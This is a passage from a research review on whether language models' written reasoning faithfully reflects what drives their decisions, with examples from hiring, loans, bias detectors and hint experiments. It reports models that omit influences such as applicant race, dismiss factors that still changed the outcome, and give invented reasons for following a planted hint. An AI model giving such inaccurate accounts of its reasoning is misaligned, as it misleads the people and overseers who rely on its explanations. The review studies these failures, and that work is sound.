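Hiring may be an unusual test case because of the pressures on companies that train these models. A company would attract far more criticism if its model disfavoured Black or female applicants than if it slightly favoured them, and reasoning that openly mentioned an applicant's race would cause trouble whichever applicants the model favoured. Training could have produced both the preference and the complete omission of race and gender from the reasoning, even if nobody intended that. If so, the omission may have more to do with the subject of hiring than with written reasoning in general. The same pressures don't discourage a model from mentioning race when its task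 is to judge a post about race.

This is speculation about training that few outsiders can examine, and the reasoning was incomplete whatever the cause. Researchers could check it by testing whether models also leave out influences that nobody has a reason to hide.

### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search, so that researchers don't have to guess in advance which biases a model has. They applied it to hiring, loan applications and university admissions. It works in five steps:

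1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens it. A separate check discards factors whose edits also change something else, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model reasons about the original applications and decides on them. If its reasoning cites a factor as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of cases, the system drops that factor.
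4. The tested model decides on both versions of each application. Where the decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasoning for either one cites the factor. The 30% limit applies again.
5. A statistical test determines whether the factor changed more decisions in one direction than in the other.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores all the pairs in which the two decisions agree. If *m* applications succeed only in the first version and *n* only in the second, the test calculates

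(*m* − *n*)² ÷ (*m* + *n*)

Suppose a bank's model considers 1,000 loan applications, each in a female and a male version. It approves 70 only in the female version and 30 only in the male one. Women have an advantage of 4 percentage points, and the test statistic is 40² ÷ 100 = 16. Chance alone would produce a value that large about 6 times in 100,000. The system tests many factors, and some would pass an ordinary test by luck, so it uses a stricter limit. It divides the usual 0.05 by the number of factors, which gives about 0.0006 for 90 factors.

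Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models and found 52 effects that passed every step. They give these examples:

| Factor favoured | Model and decision | Advantage | Changed decisions whose reasoning cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
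| Spanish language skills | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Good English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

In one of the loan applications, a 55-year-old janitor reports an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that the figure was implausibly high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, and it rejected the application. When the text described him as African American, the model called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. Suspicion about his income therefore can't be the whole reason for the rejection, although it is sensible and a reader would probably accept it as the reason.

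Two factors in the table, speaking Spanish and formal writing, bear on the question about developers' incentives. A preference for either would be uncontroversial, yet QwQ-32B's reasoning seldom cited an applicant's ability to speak Spanish. Models also omit influences when there is no obvious reason to hide them, so avoiding controversy can't explain all the omissions.

The reasoning did include some of the largest influences. In one test, moving an applicant's address to the city where the job was raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location every time the decision changed. Signs of a willingness to learn had an effect of 18 points, and the reasoning always cited that too. Both are ordinary considerations in hiring, so perhaps models tend to write down the reasons people usually give for such decisions, whether or not other things also influenced them. That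 would make the reasoning less useful for diagnosing a bias detector, because the usual reasons for calling a text harmless will rarely include the shortcut that produced the error.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether their system could find biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either openly or without mentioning it. The system found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

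However, the count of 52 includes several versions of the same effect, since the system tested gender in hiring in six ways, for instance by changing pronouns or first names. For 17 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, but the intervals are wider than they should be because the formula treats the two versions of an application as unrelated. The average effect of 3.4 points is probably somewhat too high, because it includes only effects large enough to pass the test.

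The results also don't show how often reasoning is faithful, because the system looks only for unfaithful cases, and it misses some of those. For example, if the reasoning cites a factor in 40% of the changed decisions, the system drops that factor, even though the reasoning for the other 60% doesn't mention it.

Counting mentions can also miss false explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor in its reasoning for 67.5% of the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the system reported few hidden biases for Grok and none in admissions. But in its reasoning about loans, Grok often noted an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, which the study counts as a mention. If the background still changed the decision, the dismissal was false, which is arguably worse than an omission.

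QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are based on the same model, but only QwQ was further trained to reason at length. This training did not help in the one direct comparison, on loan applications, where the system found the same number of hidden biases in each.

Gemma 3 12B is the only one of the seven models that counts as a small classifier here. It had hidden preferences in all three tasks. In admissions, for example, it gave a 5.8-point advantage to applicants whose names did not sound White.

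Someone could run the same search on a bias detector with posts in place of applications, but the third and fourth steps would need to change. Suppose the accordion classifier could write reasons and explained its labels with "The post implies that accordion players steal food." A checker might well count this as citing accordions, and the system would then discard the one factor that determines every label. For a detector, the checker would have to check how the explanation uses the group. "The post insults accordion players" and "the post contains the word 'accordion'" mention the same group but predict different labels when someone removes the insult.

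Factors unrelated to the definition of bias would be easier to study. For example, a detector might be more likely to flag posts with spelling mistakes, swearing or dialect features. If editing one of these changes the label, researchers can check whether the explanation mentions it, just as they can in hiring.

### Do biased answers come with biased reasoning?

Two other studies used smaller models and checked the reasoning for stereotypes instead of testing which influences it left out. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), Rajwal, Garg and colleagues had five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answer BBQ questions and explain their answers. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then labelled each explanation biased or unbiased. The researchers calculated the correlation between biased explanations and biased answers for each of 11 kinds of bias.

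The correlation was below 0.6 in every case. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 across the five models. For sexual orientation, it was statistically significant in only one model, although BBQ has relatively few questions about it. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that, "unlike human beings", the models do not always have biased thoughts when they make biased decisions. But they did not test people, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people's stated reasons also leave out real influences.

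It is tempting to read a low correlation as proof that the explanations were unfaithful, but faithful explanations can produce one too. When both measures are simply "yes" or "no", the correlation is

*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

where *a* is the number of biased answers with biased explanations, *b* the biased answers with unbiased explanations, *c* the unbiased answers with biased explanations, and *d* the cases in which neither is biased.

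Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased. On BBQ, a model can also be wrong because it misread the text, because it answered "unknown" when the text gave the answer, or because it picked the person the stereotype does not fit. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong, 100 because of a stereotype and 100 because it misread the text. If its explanations are always faithful, they contain a stereotype only in the first 100 cases. Then *a* = 100, *b* = 100, *c* = 0 and *d* = 800, and the correlation is only 0.67.

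Mistakes in labelling the explanations reduce the correlation further. If the labelling model is wrong about one explanation in ten, it will label as biased 90 of the 100 biased explanations, 10 of the explanations for misreadings and 80 of those for correct answers. Now *a* = 100, *b* = 100, *c* = 80 and *d* = 720, and the correlation falls to 0.42. That is in the middle of the range the study reports for age, nationality and socioeconomic status, even though every explanation in the example is faithful.

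A high correlation between biased answers and biased explanations would not prove that the explanations are faithful either. A model might choose its answers by the order of the options and then justify each wrong choice with a stereotype. The correlation would then be perfect, even though none of the explanations gave the real reason for the answer.

The model was prompted to give an "answer" and then an "explanation", so the study's "chains of thought" were probably post-hoc explanations.

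In another experiment, Rajwal and colleagues put explanations before the answer by adding a model's earlier explanations to the prompt and having it answer again. Biased explanations made the answers worse, and unbiased ones generally improved them. So these models can use written reasoning when it is in the prompt. The improvement may simply come from copying, though, because an unbiased explanation of an ambiguous question will often state the correct answer, which is that the text doesn't give enough information.

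Testing faithfulness directly would have required counterfactual edits. But the correlations show that a reader who checks explanations for stereotypes will miss many wrong answers.

### Gender bias in the reasoning and inside the model

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, the study that coded chains of thought for seven behaviours, used questions about gender from four benchmarks. The correct answer was always that the question could not be settled. Two of its models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave this answer more often when they reasoned first, but the improvement depended heavily on the benchmark:

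| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B, without → with reasoning | Mistral-7B, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43.2% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 94.8% |
| SocioEconomicQA | 22.1% → 31.3% | 64.7% → 79.5% |
| StereoSet | 32.2% → 40.4% | 59.6% → 59.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 45.8% → 48.5% | 69.1% → 83.2% |

The study also tested three Qwen models, but its two sets of results for those disagree with each other.

The researchers suspect that the models did well on BBQ because they had seen it during training. Some chains of thought about ambiguous BBQ questions contained sentences copied word for word from the versions that have an answer. Openly biased statements appeared only in response to SocioEconomicQA, which the researchers describe as the only benchmark too recent for the models to have learned.

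The wording of the questions could also explain this. One SocioEconomicQA question is about who "consistently misses bill payments" and has "women" and "men" as answers, which invites a generalisation about a whole sex. BBQ questions are about two particular people. If familiarity is the cause, though, tests on well-known datasets will make a model's reasoning look less biased than it would be on new posts. Tests of a detector should therefore include texts the model can't have seen.

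Some of the biased answers came with reasoning that may have been faithful. One chain of thought cited the overrepresentation of men among homeless people as the reason for answering "men". The researchers use this as an example of correct reasoning because the conclusion follows from a plausible explanation. The answer still counts as biased because the question didn't contain enough information to support it. Nothing suggests that the answer had a different basis from the one given. A reader could tell from the text that the mistake was using a statistic to answer a question the model should have declined to answer.

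Other biased answers followed reasoning that supported a different answer or reached no conclusion, which the study calls dissociation. This was especially common in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers limited every chain of thought to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and acknowledge that this may have cut off the more verbose models. A model that was cut off had to answer before it had finished reasoning, so a missing conclusion is weak evidence of how it would normally behave. Without the limit, dissociation would be strong evidence that the written reasoning had not determined the answer.

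Annotators also found some behaviours hard to recognise. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa), averaged 0.63 across the seven behaviours but was only 0.45 for whether a chain of thought contradicted the question or made up new facts. Someone who reads a chain of thought to find out why a detector failed will have to make similar judgements, usually without a second annotator.

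The study then examined the models' internals. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier word when it processes the next. For every head, the researchers compared the attention to the stereotypical option, *A*ₛ, with the attention to the anti-stereotypical one, *A*ₐ:

score = Σ (*A*ₛ + *A*ₐ) log(*A*ₛ ÷ *A*ₐ)

The sum covers all positions in the text. A positive score means that the head attended more to the stereotype than to its opposite, and a score near zero means that it attended to both equally or to neither. In the Qwen models, a few clusters of heads had strongly positive scores when the model chose the stereotype, strongly negative scores when it chose the opposite, and scores close to zero when it chose neither. Having the model reason before answering made attention more balanced overall, but did not reliably bring these heads'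 scores closer to zero.

The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's activations which kind of answer it had given. Most probes succeeded whether or not the model had written out its reasoning, even in layers with low attention scores. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* concludes that reasoning changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves the gender bias encoded inside it.

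Neither measurement establishes that much. The researchers calculated the attention scores after adding the model's answer to the text, so a head might attend more to the stereotypical option because the model had just chosen it. The attention would then be a result of the answer, not its cause. According to the study's appendix, the probes' input came from the position of the answer itself, so a probe could succeed by detecting the answer. The researchers concede that such leakage may have inflated the results.

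Cox and colleagues avoided this by recording activations before the reasoning began. A similar experiment on a small bias detector could show whether its label was already settled when it started to write. If it was, an error in the reasoning probably didn't cause the wrong label.

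## Are small models' explanations of themselves less faithful than large models'?

Explanations from models with about a billion parameters or fewer seem less faithful than those from larger models. Above a few billion parameters, size predicts little about faithfulness, and smaller models score better on some measures. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things: how much an answer depends on the written reasoning, how well an explanation helps an observer predict other answers, or how often the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer.

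### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

If a model would give the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce that answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by tampering with the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model. They made four kinds of change:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
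- They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there.
- They reworded the start of the chain and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't seem to come from information hidden in the phrasing. Dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit either.

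The first two changes test reliance directly. For each task, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain they had kept, or how far into it they had put the mistake. The area above that curve is a score for reliance, which is 0 if the answer never changes. These are four of their eight multiple-choice tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Reliance, chain cut short | Reliance, mistake inserted |
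|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning in algebra, but hardly at all on science questions it could answer without reasoning. Relying on reasoning did not always help accuracy, which barely improved in logic and fell in text completion. Reasoning also reduced Mistral-7B's weighted accuracy on stereotypes.

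To study size, Lanham and colleagues measured how often models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters gave the same answer with and without reasoning, a test that takes less compute. On six of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often and so counted as the most faithful. The researchers suggest that larger models can often get the answer without reasoning, while smaller ones can't yet make good use of it. On addition problems of controlled difficulty, reliance on reasoning fell as the models got larger and as the problems got easier.

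A model of 13 billion parameters is at the upper limit of what counts as a small classifier here, so this is somewhat encouraging for small bias detectors. It doesn't show that their explanations are faithful, because an answer can depend on reasoning that misstates the answer's basis. Suppose the accordion classifier wrote "this implies theft" whenever it met the word "accordion", then took its label from that sentence. Deleting the sentence would change the label, so the classifier would pass the test even though the word had triggered both the sentence and the label.

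### Reliance and accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three families of openly available models, the smallest with 70 million parameters. The most faithful size was different this time, at about 1 billion parameters in the Pythia family and 7 billion, the smallest available, in the Llama 2 family. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend.

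They also found a flaw in the measure. A very small model that can't do a task may pick option A almost every time. Its answer is then the same with and without reasoning, and the measure counts its reasoning as unfaithful, although the real cause is a preference for one letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and recorded how often the model picked the same letter:

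corrected unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling

A model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that guesses at random among four options also scores 1, because both shares are 0.25. A model that is always right gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but the correct option keeps its letter in only a quarter of the shuffles. It therefore scores 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 and counts as the least faithful of the three.

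With the correction, the tiny models no longer looked especially unfaithful. But the scores now rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of their variation, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a model's reasoning becomes less faithful just because the model gets better at a task, and they advise against using the measure. The correction itself probably creates some of this correlation, because a model can score well above 1 only if it chooses options by their content, which weak models seldom do.

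A bias detector has only two labels, which makes agreement by chance even more likely. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B detector that flagged three out of four harmless texts labelled about 91% of its benchmark "biased". Two independent sets of labels with that proportion would agree about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). So if such a detector gives the same label with and without reasoning 84% of the time, that agreement doesn't show whether it used the reasoning.

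### Do explanations help predict other answers?

The strongest evidence that explanations carry information comes from the simulatability tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In these tests, a model answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model sees the case and the answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts how the first model will answer for a similar case.

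The study covered 18 models, from Qwen 3 0.6B (600 million parameters) to large commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except in the moral dilemmas, the pairs were existing records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd sentences that result from inserting random words.

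The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. They eliminated 10.8 of the 29.6 percentage points of error, giving a score of 36.5%.

This was the highest score of all 18 models, though several larger ones were close behind. Explanations helped for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The table also gives the share of explanations that the study calls "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them:

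| Model | Score | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.4% | 7.8% |

In the Qwen family, the score rose with every increase in size and was 29.2% at 8 billion parameters. The commercial models showed no clear trend. The explanations of a small generative classifier (4 to 13 billion parameters) may therefore be about as faithful as those of a much larger model, at least on tasks like these.

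The smallest Qwen model almost always gave the same answer throughout a dataset. This resembles the letter preference that Bentham and colleagues found, and it may explain the low score. If a model hardly responds to the details of a case, an explanation that cites those details will mislead a predictor.

GPT-5.2 gave one highly misleading explanation when it had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. However, the study counts an explanation as highly misleading whenever all the predictors are wrong, even if they would have been wrong without it, so the percentages may overstate how many errors the explanations caused.

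The overall gain is convincing because the method could also have shown that explanations were useless or harmful. But a better prediction doesn't prove that the explanation gave the right cause. Without explanations, predictors tended to expect too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. Some explanations may have helped just by making predictors more cautious, and explanations from other models provided most of the same benefit.

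Scores were also much lower on the tasks closest to social bias. The average was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, which often involve sex, age or social status. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores, which means their explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B, which counts as a small classifier, scored −30.4%.

A smaller experiment used BBQ, with questions such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. Both are too large to count as small classifiers, and no smaller models were tested. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations hid a prejudice. In the income data, changes to a person's race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more common, whereas changes to education or occupation did.

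Training also seems to matter. The scores of two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, rose during the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into an assistant. A small model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show which of its explanations to trust. Commercial models' explanations were more useful when the model reported high confidence, but smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

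Results on model size differ across other measures of faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* found that larger models did better, but the largest models did not score highest in the tests by Matton and colleagues or in NeuroFaith. Size may not have a single effect on faithfulness.

### Does the reasoning mention a hint that changed the answer?

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) studied 12 downloadable models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, all of them reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. The models answered 498 exam questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They were told, for example, that a Stanford professor favoured that answer or that it came from a stolen answer key.

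In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the written reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

Model size accounted for only about 7% of the variation in faithfulness. The faithfulness rate was 57% for OLMo-3-7B and 61% for the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B and 81% for OLMo-3.1-32B. But the 12 models come from nine developers who trained them differently, which could hide a real effect of size.

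The two OLMo models are a better comparison because the same institute built them, and the larger one seems more faithful. But the order reversed when Young used a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. By that method, the smaller OLMo model scored 80% and the larger one 72%.

The two methods gave the most different results for the hint that cited a professor's opinion. The phrase search and panel counted the reasoning as acknowledging this hint in 97.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in only 53.9%. This is probably because the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Claude judged whether the answer depended on it.

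These rates may also overstate how faithful a bias detector's explanations are. A model can easily repeat a hint because it is a sentence in the prompt, but the accordion classifier's habit came from its training data, and nothing in the post describes it.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same experiment to compare the hidden reasoning with the answer that a user sees. It searched both for keywords related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed one:

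| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the visible answers would miss most of the hints' influence. The larger OLMo model left the hint out of its visible answer in 88% of cases, compared with 59% for the smaller one, but one pair of models can't establish a trend.

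The gap is less like concealment than it sounds, because many visible answers were a single letter and the prompt had asked the models to select an answer, not to justify it. For example, GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its visible answers, but for one type of hint it gave only the letter in 447 of 452 cases. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily occur by chance in reasoning thousands of words long.

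A few visible answers are more worrying because they contain invented reasons. In one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's hidden reasoning included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. But the hint pointed to option D, that diabetic patients have fewer deposits on their catheters. The visible answer chose D on the grounds that these patients produce more dilute urine, an argument absent from the hidden reasoning. Anyone diagnosing the error from the visible answer would blame a mistaken belief about urine, when the model had followed the hint.

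### Training a small detector to explain itself

All of these studies test models on explanations that they already produce. Developers can also train a small detector on explanations written for it, which improves both its reasons and its labels. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *HARE*, had GPT-3.5 explain step by step why posts from Social Bias Frames and Latent Hatred were or were not offensive. In one version, GPT-3.5 also saw the annotators' notes on the group targeted and the stereotype implied. The researchers then trained much smaller models to produce a label followed by an explanation. The table gives the accuracy of three of them, using the version with notes:

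| Model | Social Bias Frames, labels only → with explanations | Latent Hatred, labels only → with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 small (77 million parameters) | 82.6% → 84.4% | 77.6% → 78.5% |
| Flan-T5 base (248 million) | 82.4% → 84.7% | 78.0% → 80.4% |
| Flan-T5 large (783 million) | 81.7% → 84.9% | 78.4% → 81.5% |

Even the smallest of these was more accurate than GPT-3.5, which scored at most 80.1% and 74.0%. The training also helped with unfamiliar data. After training on Social Bias Frames, the largest model labelled 71.6% of HateXplain posts correctly, compared with 64.4% when it learned from labels alone.

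None of this shows that the explanations give the model's actual reasons for its labels. They are post-hoc, so any benefit must come from how training changed the model's parameters. Learning to explain may have taught the model to recognise insinuations, but it also saw each post with four or eight different explanations, and the variety alone may have helped. Training another copy on posts paired with explanations written for other posts would help separate these possibilities.

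Yang and colleagues' training, like BiasGuard's, rewards reasons merely for accompanying a correct label, since they discarded GPT-3.5's explanation only if its label was wrong. They kept its explanation of a joke about slavery, for example. The annotators had written that the joke treats Black people as inferior, but one of GPT-3.5's reasons was that the joke stereotypes white people. A detector trained on such examples can give the right label with a questionable reason.

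Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 50 of the detectors' explanations, all for hateful posts that every method had labelled correctly, so the grades don't show how good the explanations are when the detector is wrong. When the researchers looked at some errors themselves, they found that the trained detectors had sometimes become too sensitive to potentially harmful words and flagged harmless posts. An explanation of why such a post is offensive would hide this oversensitivity.

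In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) had two small models, a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, write much of their own training material. Each model wrote one explanation for a post's correct label and others for the incorrect labels. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train each model to prefer the explanation for the correct label.

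With at most 256 examples per label, Llama reached a macro-F1 of 0.64 on HateXplain, up from 0.58 before the preference training. Llama trained on all the data without explanations did better on HateXplain, at 0.72, but worse on the main Latent Hatred task, where it scored 0.62 and the preference-trained model scored 0.69.

The content of the explanations may contribute little to these gains. Each pair contrasts a right label with a wrong one, which is useful training in itself. When the researchers used the same kind of material with a method that marks each explanation as good or bad without pairing them, Llama did not improve on HateXplain and got worse on the other two tasks.

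GPT-4o-mini judged over 96% of the finished detectors' explanations to be consistent with their labels. But the method depends on the models' ability to write an explanation for any label, including a wrong one. A detector with that ability can write a consistent explanation for any mistake, whatever caused it.

When Nghiem and colleagues trained T5 on Llama's explanations, T5's own explanations took on Llama's style, and its macro-F1 on HateXplain rose to 0.66. Human judges had preferred Llama's explanations three to one for harmless posts, but had no clear preference for offensive or hateful posts. So a small detector can learn to write explanations that people find more convincing. Counterfactual edits could show whether those explanations are also more faithful.

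## Can a stronger model explain a small classifier's mistakes?

A fine-tuned encoder can't explain its own errors, so developers can ask a large language model to explain them. The large model's explanation is a hypothesis, sometimes a good one, but not a report of what happened inside the encoder.

### What the stronger model sees

The large model's prompt usually contains only the post, the classifier's label and sometimes the correct label. Suppose the town with a prejudice against musicians has a second classifier, which labels a post biased only if it contains an exclamation mark. Both classifiers label the post about the flute players and the biscuits harmless, but for different reasons. Replacing the flute with an accordion would change only the first classifier's label, and adding an exclamation mark would change only the second's. The large model gets exactly the same prompt for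 both errors, so even a more capable model couldn't tell which explanation fits which classifier.

General knowledge still helps a large model explain a classifier's mistakes. The model may have learned that hate-speech classifiers often react to group names. That is a sensible first guess when a classifier flags a harmless post about Muslims, but it will be wrong whenever that classifier is unusual.

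A language model can fluently explain a choice it had no reason for. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), random sampling determined which of several options a model chose, and the model later justified whichever option it had chosen. When the researchers put both a choice and a reason for it in the model's context beforehand, the model gave that reason, so language models can evidently report a cause that is in their context.

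### Withholding or falsifying the label

To find out how much an explanation owes to the classifier, a developer can leave the classifier's label out of the prompt, or put in a false one, and see whether the story changes. For the flute post, a large model might reply as follows:

| Label in the prompt | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| None | The post hints that flute players steal food, which a classifier could easily miss. |
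| Harmless (the real label) | The classifier missed the hint that flute players steal food. |
| Biased (a false label) | The classifier recognised the hint that flute players steal food. |

The first two explanations are almost the same, so the real label added very little. The third fluently explains a decision the classifier never made. If readers find it as convincing as the second, then a convincing explanation is not evidence that the large model has found the cause.

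Leaving out the dataset's label as well can help reveal labeling errors. If the large model then argues that the post is harmless, that label may be wrong, as it perhaps was for the tweet about the Palestinian journalist.

Researchers have disagreed about whether an explanation should depend on the label. *LIREx* (2020), which generates explanations of how two sentences relate, warns that including a label in the input forces the generator to justify that label, even when no good reason for it exists. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) argues instead that a faithful explanation should be impossible to write from the text alone. Its training method hides the label and rewards the explainer for being as uncertain as possible about what to write.

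Both concerns are reasonable. An explanation that stays the same when the label changes can't be about the classifier's decision. But *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that changing the label may change the explanation whether or not the original was faithful. For example, the second and third explanations in the table differ, and both are wrong about the accordion classifier.

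A stricter version of the test would measure how much each explanation helps an observer predict the classifier's labels for edited copies of the post. Suppose the observer is right 70% of the time with no explanation, 76% with explanations written without seeing the classifier's label for the original post, and 77% with explanations written after seeing it. Six of the seven points gained would then come from general knowledge, and only one from knowing the classifier's label.

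No published study appears to have tested this on a bias classifier. The closest design comes from research on language models as judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries of a document and explain their verdicts. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was really better. The summaries had either no labels, labels naming the kind of program that had supposedly written each one, the same labels swapped, or a credible-looking but meaningless badge.

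In one test, the judges gave their verdicts with the labels swapped and then saw the original labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had stayed the same. When they first had to write down quotes as evidence and could not revise them, they changed only 5% to 22%. The difference probably overstates the benefit of this procedure, because judges who followed it called most pairs a tie and had less reason to switch sides.

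Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict did not. They give an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means that two explanations are identical and 0.5 that they are unrelated. These figures are hard to accept because they would make two explanations of the same verdict less alike than unrelated texts.

For classifiers, the design needs to compare how well the explanations predict the classifier's behaviour instead of how much their wording changes. An explanation of a label should change with the label, whereas a judge's explanation shouldn't depend at all on where a summary came from.

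### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider can?

How much an outside explanation loses depends on privileged access, a model's supposed ability to draw on internal information that an observer lacks.

A model that appears to have privileged access to its own state may only be inferring that state from text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes research on whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. One model seemed able to do this after writing a sentence, but when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

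The standard test therefore trains a copy of the target model and a different model on the same data about the target. If the copy explains the target better, it probably has some information that the data doesn't contain.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used this test and found an advantage for self-explanation. The researchers ran experiments on a target model to collect correct answers to three kinds of question, then trained explainers to give those answers in words:

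- What kind of text activates a particular direction in the target's activations?
- How does the target's output change if some of its activations come from another sentence, for example one about Rome instead of Paris?
- How does the target's answer to an exam question change without a hint such as "The answer is B"?

For the first question, the explainer received the direction as a list of numbers. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing directions in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer. Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times as large as the target, scored 63.9.

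Greater size evidently didn't make up for being a different model, but the larger model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a simple mapping from the target's activations to its own. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target with very similar activations, scored 77.0, as high as the target itself. The advantage seems to come from a compatible internal format, which closely related models share.

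For the other two questions, the table gives the share of explanations that exactly matched the correct answer:

| Target | Question | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Changed activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Changed activations | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
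| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The hint question is the most relevant to outside explanation, because the explainer saw only text. Here too, the advantage may arise simply because a copy of Qwen3-8B can largely predict the target's answer without the hint by answering the exam question itself. It has the same knowledge and gaps as the target, while Llama has different ones. This counts as privileged access, but it is closer to running the model again than to understanding why it chose an answer.

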